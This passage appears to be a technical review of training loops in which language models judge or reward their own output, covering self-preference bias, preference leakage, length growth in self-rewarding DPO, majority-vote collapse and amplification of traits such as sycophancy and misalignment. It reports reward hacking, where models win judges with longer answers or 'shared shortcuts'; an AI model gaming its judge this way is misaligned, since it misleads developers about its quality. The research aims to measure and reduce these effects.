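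*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed the bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

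These results can be converted into $b$. An answer that moves up one place beats one more of its seven competitors, so moving up 1.22 places adds about 17 percentage points to its chance of winning a comparison. If the other judges rated the two answers in a pair as equal, $b$ would be about 0.17 for the average judge, 0.05 for the Qwen model and 0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Win rates alone would have been misleading. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 19% of its competitors but still placed it higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of competitors, and the other judges also ranked its answers best overall. Its bias of 0.97 places was close to the largest possible, since the other judges already placed its answers about second on average.

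Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues used other models' opinions as their standard. A judge would therefore count as biased if it correctly saw merit in its own answer that the other models missed.

In their data, doubling an answer's length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average gain from being judged by the model that wrote it. Length varies among a single model's answers, so longer answers can become more common even in a pool where authorship has no effect.

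Some AI judges favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two separate judges had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs from other models. If a judge is equally consistent in the two kinds of pair, the difference equals $b$. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The difference ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

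Yang and colleagues' measure depends on how well the two scoring judges could identify answers of equal quality, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. The subtraction also doesn't remove every ordinary preference. A judge that gives higher scores to long answers and also writes long answers would appear to favour itself, even if it treated everyone's long answers the same way.

Separating a judge's bias from real differences in quality matters less for predicting what a loop will do than for ranking models on a leaderboard. The $b$ in the mixed-pool formula is the judge's whole preference for its own model's answers, whether or not those answers are better. Developers can separate bias from quality to judge whether the resulting change is likely to be an improvement.

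### The effects of names and style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times each. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier identified the source of a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

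After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, and including them raises it to 0.18. A further analysis of all ten judges found no significant average effect but large differences between them, so an average near zero doesn't show that each judge was neutral.

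The researchers next told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whoever had made the selection. The effect was smaller for research proposals, where the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The two findings may be compatible, since a judge that doesn't know which model it is can't use the names to identify its own answers. Even without names, the judges also had plenty of style to react to in the medical answers.

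Developers can easily leave authorship labels out of a training loop, but the medical results suggest that this won't remove much of the bias, because most of it was present without labels.

### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use that term for scores inflated because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

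The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average with the two teachers in the comparison. If each of two judges gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. For equally good students, the score is therefore twice $b$. Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judges and the models that wrote the training answers, using Mistral-7B students and the GPT–Gemini pair:

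| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score | Approximate $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 0.12 |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% | 0.10 |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% | 0.11 |
| Same model series | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 0.01 |

In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the data for a new student. The judge favoured the new student's answers almost as strongly as the first student's, even when the prompts had changed, so whatever it was responding to was highly heritable.

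The score was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They may have been impartial, or they may have had similar preferences. The score measures only disagreement between judges, so it would not show a bias they shared.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them directly, their accuracy was around chance or worse. The answers did carry distinctive features, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for the GPT–Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was greater on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics, where taste matters less.

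The medical experiment is further evidence that judges favour answers from related models. It included two models from each of four developers, and judges ranked their family's two answers, one of which was their own, an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The 1.22-place advantage for own answers was measured against all other judges, including the judge's sibling (the other model from the same developer). Together, these figures imply that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and their sibling's about 1.2 places higher. A developer who mixes answers from several versions of one model should probably count them all as "own" when estimating $q$.

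Li and colleagues also tested a DPO version, in which the teachers supplied only preference labels for pairs of answers, and the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This suggests that a student picks up a judge's preferences much more strongly when it is trained to copy the judge's answers than when the judge only chooses between answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because both the loss function and the source of the text changed.

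*Open Character Training (2025)* combines both routes. Its DPO pairs set a teacher model's answers, written in the desired character, against the student's. The teacher's answer is always the chosen one, so the label matches authorship exactly. The student can therefore pick up any habit that distinguishes the teacher's answers from its own, whether or not the character description includes it.

### Reducing the bias in the judge

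Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then take a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong bias. Much of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. But in the medical experiment, the bias was about the same whether or not judges had a five-part scoring guide, so adding criteria isn't a reliable remedy.

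Asking a judge to reason before it votes has had mixed results. Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes increased self-preference, particularly in Qwen models. When a judge was scoring a related model, Li and colleagues reduced the bias by correcting the scores afterward with a separate set of examples. The gap between errors favouring the related model and errors against it fell from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Instructing the judge to be fair brought no improvement.

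*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) changes the judge's internal activations as it judges. This reversed up to 97% of the votes the researchers had classified as unjustified self-preference. The votes were on news summaries, which was one of the tasks where Roytburg and colleagues later found that GPT-4 had no excess preference for its own work, so some of the reversed votes may have been ordinary mistakes.

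### From one round to many

Measurements show that some AI judges favour their own model's answers, but this bias varies widely and often looks larger than it is. Researchers have done much less to test how it affects repeated training. Li and colleagues' extra generation comes closest. It shows that a student can pass on features the judge likes, but it doesn't show that the judge's choices make those features more common.

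A direct test would run the same mixed-pool loop with two judges of similar accuracy, one related to the model and one unrelated, and record $q$, $b$ and the trait's frequency in each round. Repeating the loop with each judge on only the model's own answers would show how much of the effect comes from features that vary within its output. If the related judge moved the trait as far in that loop as in the mixed-pool one, authorship would not explain the effect.

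A developer also cannot assume that $b$ stays constant. As a model learns from a mixed pool, its answers become more like the outside ones, so the judge has fewer differences to tell them apart by. Retraining the judge in each round can also change $b$.

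## Loops in which the judge is retrained with the model

When the model in training is also the judge, a trait and the selection acting on it may change together. Answers more than doubled in length over two rounds of DPO in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the best-known of this kind.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model, on 3,200 answers that people had written and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as human raters had. Each round of the loop then had five steps:

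1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It scores every answer three times, and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. Prompts on which the two scores tie drop out.
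5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, starting from its current weights, and the new model begins the next round.

The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

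In direct comparisons, the model after one round beat the starting model on 55.5% of prompts, lost on 11.7%, and tied on the rest. The model after two rounds beat the one-round model on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%.

The model's agreement with human rankings rose by three percentage points after DPO training, although the DPO pairs contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions for grading. The gain is small next to the 13.6 points that the original grading examples added, but it is some evidence that training a model to write can change how it judges.

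### Answer length as a test case

We can check whether chance could have made the answers longer by assuming, generously, that their lengths had a standard deviation as large as their mean. The average length of 3,964 independent answers would then have a standard error of about 17 characters, and the first rise was 460. Even with an effective population size of only 98, as in the earlier example of noisy training, the standard error would be 110 characters in the first round and about 157 in the second. The first rise would still be about four times its standard error, and the second about six times.

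If the judge had ignored length, the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers would typically have differed by only about 25 characters. DPO could exaggerate an accidental difference like this, but it would have had to magnify it nearly twentyfold.

Length also rose in other runs. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the self-rewarding procedure with Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds, and mean response length rose from 1,324 to 1,882 characters. A consistent rise could come from the judge's choices or from a tendency of DPO itself (a learner bias). Separating the two requires changing how the loop selects responses.

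*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports such a test. For each prompt, the researchers treated all answers scoring near the top of the range as equally good and used the shortest as the chosen answer. They used the longest answer near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the range counts as "near". At 0, the rule has no effect, and at 0.3, it covers the top and bottom 30%.

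They then trained the same third-round self-rewarding model, whose answers averaged 1,967 characters, for one more round with different values of $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Mean length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

With the same starting model and training method, answers got longer or shorter depending on which pairs were chosen. This is strong evidence that selection contributed to the increase in length, although DPO may have amplified it.

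Longer answers can also raise a model's win rate without being better. The model with the shortest answers did worst in GPT-4's raw verdicts but best after adjustment for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain some of their model's improvement. Human verdicts on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4's, but people can prefer long answers too. Length probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9% in Wang and colleagues' rerun.

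Judging by the size of the second rise, DPO probably pushed the model beyond the length of the answers it chose. The longest of four candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean length. If the model had only copied its chosen answers, a rise of 1,000 characters would have required a standard deviation of about 970 characters among answers to the same prompt, even with a judge that always preferred the longest. Answers averaging 1,552 characters are unlikely to vary that much. The comparison is rough because the published lengths come from test prompts, not training prompts.

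### A judge for the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a loop that also trains the model's judging directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. It then acts as a "meta-judge" for the answer whose scores vary most, comparing pairs of its gradings and picking the better grading in each pair. DPO trains the model on both the answer pairs and the grading pairs.

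The loop ran for four rounds, with length control in every round and judge training in the first two. Mean length stayed close to 2,000 characters, at 1,949, 2,001, 2,064 and 2,003. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. A self-rewarding loop with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%.

The gradings are also a population, and the meta-judge can select for high scores. It preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's mean score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

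Scores crowded just below the maximum of 5 make good answers hard to tell apart, though raising every score by the same amount would not by itself change which answers are chosen. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose the grading it read first. When the two scores were equal, it chose that grading 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The researchers say these biases hindered further improvement.

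Judges can improve in such loops. In *J-Zero*, average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of how well judges rank answers, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% as the judge adapted to the model. The largest gain, 3.7 points, was in chat. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of any particular trait, because a judge can get better at spotting factual errors while also becoming more attracted to long answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, warns that a judge and a model that adapt too closely to each other can settle on "shared shortcuts". A benchmark built from other models' answers could easily miss a shortcut that appears only in the answers of the model being trained.

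### Fisher's runaway process

Since Ronald Fisher tried to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, biologists have studied how a trait and a preference for it can change together. A female who prefers long tails tends to mate with a long-tailed male, so her offspring tend to inherit both the tail and the preference. When long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference spreads along with the tail, even if it brings the females no benefit.

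Russell Lande put this into equations in 1981, and Mead and Arnold (2004) summarise them in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*. Let $\bar z$ be the average ornament, $\bar y$ the average preference and $F$ the total force of selection on the ornament. The genetic variance of the ornament is $G$, and its genetic covariance with the preference is $B$. In each generation,

$$
\Delta \bar z = \tfrac12 G F, \qquad \Delta \bar y = \tfrac12 B F
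$$

The factors of one half appear because selection acts only on males. The preference changes only as a correlated response, changing by $B/G$ for each unit of change in the ornament.

A simple version of the force shows when the process runs away. Suppose that preference pushes the ornament up with strength $a$ and natural selection pulls it back with strength $k$, so that $F = a\bar y - k\bar z$, with both traits measured from the point where neither force acts. The forces balance wherever $\bar y = (k/a)\,\bar z$. From one generation to the next, the force changes by

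$$
\Delta F = a\,\Delta\bar y - k\,\Delta\bar z = \tfrac12\,(aB - kG)\,F
$$

If $B/G$ is less than $k/a$, the force shrinks with each step and the population settles at a balance. If $B/G$ is greater, the force grows with each step, and ornament and preference change faster and faster. Lande's own condition also compares $B/G$ with the slope of the line on which the forces balance.

A genetic correlation between trait and preference is not enough to cause a runaway. Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be more common in nature than runaways, because stable outcomes require less extreme genetic values. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, simulations under one type of mating preference never met Lande's condition for a runaway.

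### What a runaway would require in a language model

In a training loop, the useful counterpart of $B/G$ is how much the judge's preference for a trait changes when training changes the trait by one unit, although neither genetic covariance nor the breeder's $\mathbf{G}$ has an exact equivalent there. Shared weights make this link between trait and preference possible. Training a model to write longer answers might also teach it to score long answers higher, but it might equally leave its scoring unchanged.

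In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a small coding model with reinforcement learning on whether its programs passed tests. In a second condition, they also trained the same set of added weights to repair failed programs and to pick the better of two programs. After five rounds, the model with the extra tasks was about 34 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the model trained only to write programs, even though it had a heavier penalty for moving away. It solved 77.1% of problems from an unseen test, against 79.6% for the other model.

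The experiment used one random seed, and the comparison task had only a twentieth of the weight of the repair task, so most of the movement probably had little to do with judging. The experiment shows that tasks with shared parameters can interfere with each other, but not that a preference and a trait reinforce each other.

To show a runaway in answer length, a developer would have to measure the judge's preference separately from the answers. The developer could keep a fixed set of answer pairs, each with the same content at two different lengths, and have the judge from every round score them. The difference in scores per hundred extra characters would stand for $\bar y$, and the mean length of the model's answers for $\bar z$.

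The developer would also have to test whether training a model to write longer answers makes it favour longer answers. They could use SFT, without any judging, to train copies of the starting model to write longer or shorter answers, then have each copy score the fixed pairs. If the copies that write more also favour length more, the change in preference divided by the change in length estimates the counterpart of $B/G$. The remaining quantity, $k/a$, is the extra preference needed to sustain each additional character against whatever restrains length, such as the penalty for leaving the reference model. The developer could estimate it by scoring the pairs with judges that prefer length to different degrees and letting each judge's loop settle.

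The most direct control would be a second copy of the loop with the judge frozen after the first round. If answers lengthened just as quickly in that copy, changes in the judge's weights could not explain the growth. But even a frozen judge's verdicts might change as the answers got longer. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* presents a model in which females adjust their choice to the males around them, and the runaway needs no genetic covariance. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, also find runaways in contests between males, and conclude that the common feature of runaways is a source of selection that itself evolves.

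The published answer lengths are weak evidence for or against a runaway. Answers in Yuan and colleagues' loop grew by 460 characters and then by 1,000, and growth should accelerate like this in a runaway. But the second round used 75% more pairs, and long answers probably vary more in length than short ones, both of which would speed up growth even if the judge's preference stayed the same. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, the increases shrank from 243 characters to 222, 76 and then 17, so any coupling there did not sustain the growth.

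### When the candidates become too similar

The same rerun showed how a self-rewarding loop can stall. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round, so that changes in the model's own judging would not affect the measurement. The gap between the two sets of scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers grew steadily more alike.

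Both answers in a pair come from the current model, so training that eliminates bad answers also improves the rejected ones. With seven candidates, the best and worst lie about 1.35 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The expected gap in quality is therefore about $2.7\,r\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among the candidates and $r$ is the agreement between the model's scores and that quality. A ninefold fall in this gap means that $r\sigma$ fell to a ninth of its earlier value. The representations also grew more similar, which suggests that much of the fall was in spread, the variation that selection acts on.

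The DPO update points in the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely, minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely. Wang and colleagues also prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. The constant can differ between pairs, but if it doesn't grow, the update shrinks towards zero as the representations converge.

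In practice, the weights may keep changing at a similar pace because common optimisers rescale small updates. Random differences between near-identical answers might account for more of that change, so selection would weaken relative to drift.

The remedy is to take the two answers in a pair from different stages of training. The original fine-tuned model and the current model both answer each prompt. If the original model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst, it becomes the rejected answer. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. If the future model's best answer outscores the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

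Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method's best win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The length-controlled rates were 27.9% and 19.9%, so longer answers don't explain the difference. The ordinary loop had evidently stalled when the model could still improve considerably. The advantage was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, at 33.7% against 32.9%.

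Most of the improvement came from using old rejected answers, as Roe and colleagues' iterated DPO also does. Four rounds with these answers but without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1%. Old rejected answers restore a large difference between the two answers in each pair, but that difference includes every habit the model has acquired since the start, useful or not.

### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

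Some loops skip grading and reward a model for giving its most frequent answer. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers the same problem many times, and answers that match the majority earn a reward. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. The method relies on the common observation that a model's most frequent answer is right more often than one of its answers picked at random.

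Suppose that a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and that the model gives A with probability $p$. Let the reward for an answer be the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B. Putting these rewards into the replicator equation gives

$$
\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\bigl[p-(1-p)\bigr] = p(1-p)(2p-1)
$$

If $p$ is above one half, the right-hand side is positive and A goes to fixation, while B does if $p$ is below one half. An exactly even split stays even, but any imbalance grows. Biologists call this positive frequency-dependent selection, because a type's advantage increases as it becomes more common.

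The equation has no term for whether A is correct. Its solution shows that a 60% majority takes about 6.4 units of time to reach 99%, while a 51% majority, with a tenth of the lead, takes about 11. With finite samples, chance can decide which answer wins when the lead is this small. If the model gives A 51% of the time, a majority of 15 samples will favour B in about 47% of cases.

Training of this kind can make a model more accurate but less able to correct itself. For example, suppose a set of problems has two possible answers each, and the model initially gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70% of the problems and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is then right 54% of the time, and at least one of 16 answers is almost always right. Once every problem has reached fixation, with the model always giving the answer it initially favored, a single answer is right 70% of the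 time. The chance that at least one of 16 is right is also 70%, because all the answers to a problem are now the same.

Mutation can keep the losing answer in the population. If training also replaces answers at a rate $c$ with an even mixture of A and B, the equation becomes

$$
\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2p-1) + c\left(\tfrac12-p\right) = (2p-1)\left[p(1-p)-\tfrac{c}{2}\right]
$$

Near the even split, where $p = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ changes at the rate $(\tfrac12 - c)\,\varepsilon$ to first order. A small lead therefore grows if $c$ is below 1/2, and the even mixture is stable only when $c$ exceeds 1/2. When mixing is weaker than that, the model settles at one of two unequal mixtures, $p = \tfrac12\bigl(1 \pm \sqrt{1-2c}\bigr)$, depending on which answer led at the start. If $c$ is 0.3, the leading answer ends up with about 82% of the mixture.

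### Keeping minority answers available

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, extend this analysis to any number of answers. For $n \geq 3$ answers, an even mixture is stable when $c$ is above $1/n$, and a mixture dominated by one answer can be stable until $c$ reaches $n/(4(n-1))$. For ten answers, these thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on where the model starts. Below the lower one, the answer with the largest initial share almost always comes to dominate. The thresholds are the same for the ordinary and natural gradients.

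They also prove that any form of exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but making it the majority answer requires information that distinguishes the answers, such as the results of a program that checks them.

A bonus for rare answers is a more practical form of exploration than uniform mixing, because the developer needn't list the possible answers. The bonus is a coefficient times $-\ln(\text{the answer's share of the group})$. Near fixation, a typical informative group of eight contains seven copies of the leading answer and one rival. The leading answer earns 1 more for agreement, but the rival's rarity bonus is larger by $\ln 7$ times the coefficient. The rival gains when the coefficient exceeds $1/\ln 7$, or about 0.51.

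This calculation assumes that the bonus is added before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In a group split seven to one, that division triples the reward for agreement. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up, so it has to be about three times as large near fixation.

Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction with a small mathematics model on 128 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division kept that share below 2% in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division resulted in a share of 62% to 77%, about the same as with no bonus.

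The variety made single answers less accurate. With the bonus, a single answer was correct 37% of the time, against 48% without it, though at least one of 32 answers was correct on 71% of problems, against 56%. A separate model choosing among 32 answers picked a correct one on 57% of problems with the bonus, 53% without it, and 60% when the answers came from the untrained model. On these problems, which were selected to have many wrong majorities, training on agreement left fewer good answers to choose from than no training did.

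*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a method, EVOL-RL, that improved both measures. Answers that match the majority vote still receive higher rewards, from 0.5 to 1, while all others receive −1 to −0.5. Within each group, answers whose reasoning differs more from the rest get higher rewards. The method also penalises low randomness in the choice of words and lets rare, highly rewarded answers gain probability faster.

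Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 problems with TTRL raised its single-answer accuracy on them from 67.4% to 79.3% but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right from 89.6% to 83.2%. EVOL-RL raised both, to 79.8% and 93.8%. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one sampled answer was right on problems where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, that share fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL.

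These gains don't contradict Hwang and Hwang's proof, which considers a single problem in isolation and assumes that exploration depends only on how common each answer is. EVOL-RL's bonus depends on the reasoning behind an answer, and what a model learns from one problem can change its answers to others. Zhou and colleagues prove that a small reward for variety preserves every correct line of reasoning, but their theorem assumes that the reward already identifies correct answers, which a majority vote can't guarantee.

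### Guarantees for self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. Their model doesn't grade answers against written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues' does. The reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Each round uses a version of DPO, with the current model as the reference. If training is exact, the next model is

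$$
\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}
$$

This has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature. If $\beta$ is 1 and a model initially gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the more common answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. The ranking of the answers never changes, so the one that was more common at the start wins here too.

The guarantee concerns how sure the model becomes of its own favourite answer, $y^*$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the favourite still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

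$$
\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nm})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]
$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives its favourite on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the favourite's probability in the starting model, so it is large if that model is unsure.

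The result requires $m$ and $\gamma$ to stay above zero throughout, $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, and the model class to include the ideal outcome of each update. Fu and colleagues stress that the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

The definitions make that conclusion much weaker than it sounds. The minimum $m$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/m$. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and further rounds can at most halve the bound, however many there are. A very poor starting model would make $m$ tiny and the bound useless.

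Long answers cause the same problem. If a model gives each of the 100 tokens in its most likely answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The bound would then be uninformative unless each round had at least about 38,000 pairs, even before accounting for $\gamma$ and $\delta$. It is more informative for short answers, such as a choice among a few options.

None of the assumptions requires the favourite answer to be correct or even helpful. A model that is confidently wrong at the start easily satisfies them and becomes more confident. Yuan and colleagues' judge had a scoring guide and had learned from human rankings, so it could prefer an unlikely answer to a likely one. That may be why their loop improved, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

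## Iterated DPO: where each round starts and what it is compared with

The self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed uses the latest model as the reference in every round. DPO then penalises departure only from the previous version, not from the original model. In the first round the previous version is the original, so the choice of reference has no effect. By the tenth round, a trait can appear in one answer in eight or in nearly all of them, depending on the reference.

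### What the reference model does to a trait

Suppose that a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and scores every answer with a compliment exactly $D$ points above every answer without one. DPO's ideal result multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) calls this the reference-tilted Bradley–Terry rule. It is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because the multiplication becomes an addition:

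$$
\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{D}{\beta}
$$

Each round of DPO adds $D/\beta$ to the reference model's log-odds. If the developer resets the reference to the latest model each round, the log-odds have risen by $tD/\beta$ after $t$ rounds. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the total rise is still $D/\beta$, however many rounds there are.

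A developer can also blend the two. In Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, the reference is a weighted geometric mean of the latest and original models. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the latest model, the total rise approaches $D/[\beta(1-\alpha)]$. For a trait that starts in 5% of answers, with $D/\beta = 1$, the ideal frequencies are:

| Weight on the latest model | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
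|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original reference kept) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 12.5% | 76% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 (reference reset each round) | 12.5% | 89% | 99.9% | 100% |

Even a small weight on the original model therefore stops the trait short of complete fixation, though at 0.9 the difference hardly matters.

Chen, He and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a close relative of DPO, assuming the judge ranks all the answers consistently. When the reference is always the latest model, the top-ranked answer ends up with all the probability. They also ran the equations on 4,924 sets of preferences, each built from human ratings of four answers. The final mixture of answers became more concentrated as the latest model's weight in the reference rose. If the judge's preferences go in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A),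 always using the latest model as the reference can keep the model cycling between answers indefinitely.

The formula doesn't include the weights from which a round starts. If the pairs cover every possible answer and training runs to the optimum, it reaches the same model from any starting weights. But a round that stops early stays close to where it started.

### Why developers reset the reference

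According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO typically uses the latest model as the reference for the next round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which updating the reference gave better results than keeping it fixed.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) explains one advantage of updating the reference between rounds. DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. A pair's weight is 50% when the model and the reference are identical, but only 0.7% when the model's log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses exceeds the reference's by 5, after multiplying by β. After a few rounds with a fixed reference, many pairs may therefore have almost no effect on training.

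That loss of influence also holds the compliments at 12.5%. It wastes useful data when the judge's preferences are right, but when they are mistaken, it may be the only thing that limits the damage. *TPMM-DPO* warns about the second case. Using a model distorted by noisy preferences as the next reference carries the distortion into the next round's objective.

### Seven traits and three training methods

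Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether traits grow in such loops. They gave each model one of seven traits: "bliss" (an effusive, mystical tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, or a form of misalignment that included reckless financial advice. They then trained each model repeatedly on its own output in three ways: SFT on answers to people's everyday problems, training on free-form documents, and DPO.

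After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 prompts per trait on a scale of 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if any round from the fourth onward scored at least 15 points above the seed model (the model just after it acquired the trait). Because one high round is enough, this definition will pick up some temporary rises.

In supervised training, traits mostly persisted or faded, and when one did grow, a small change in the setup could stop it. The lucky trait grew in one setting, where the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 new answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and in another set of runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

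Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 runs: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. In the main examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but persisted or faded with 50.

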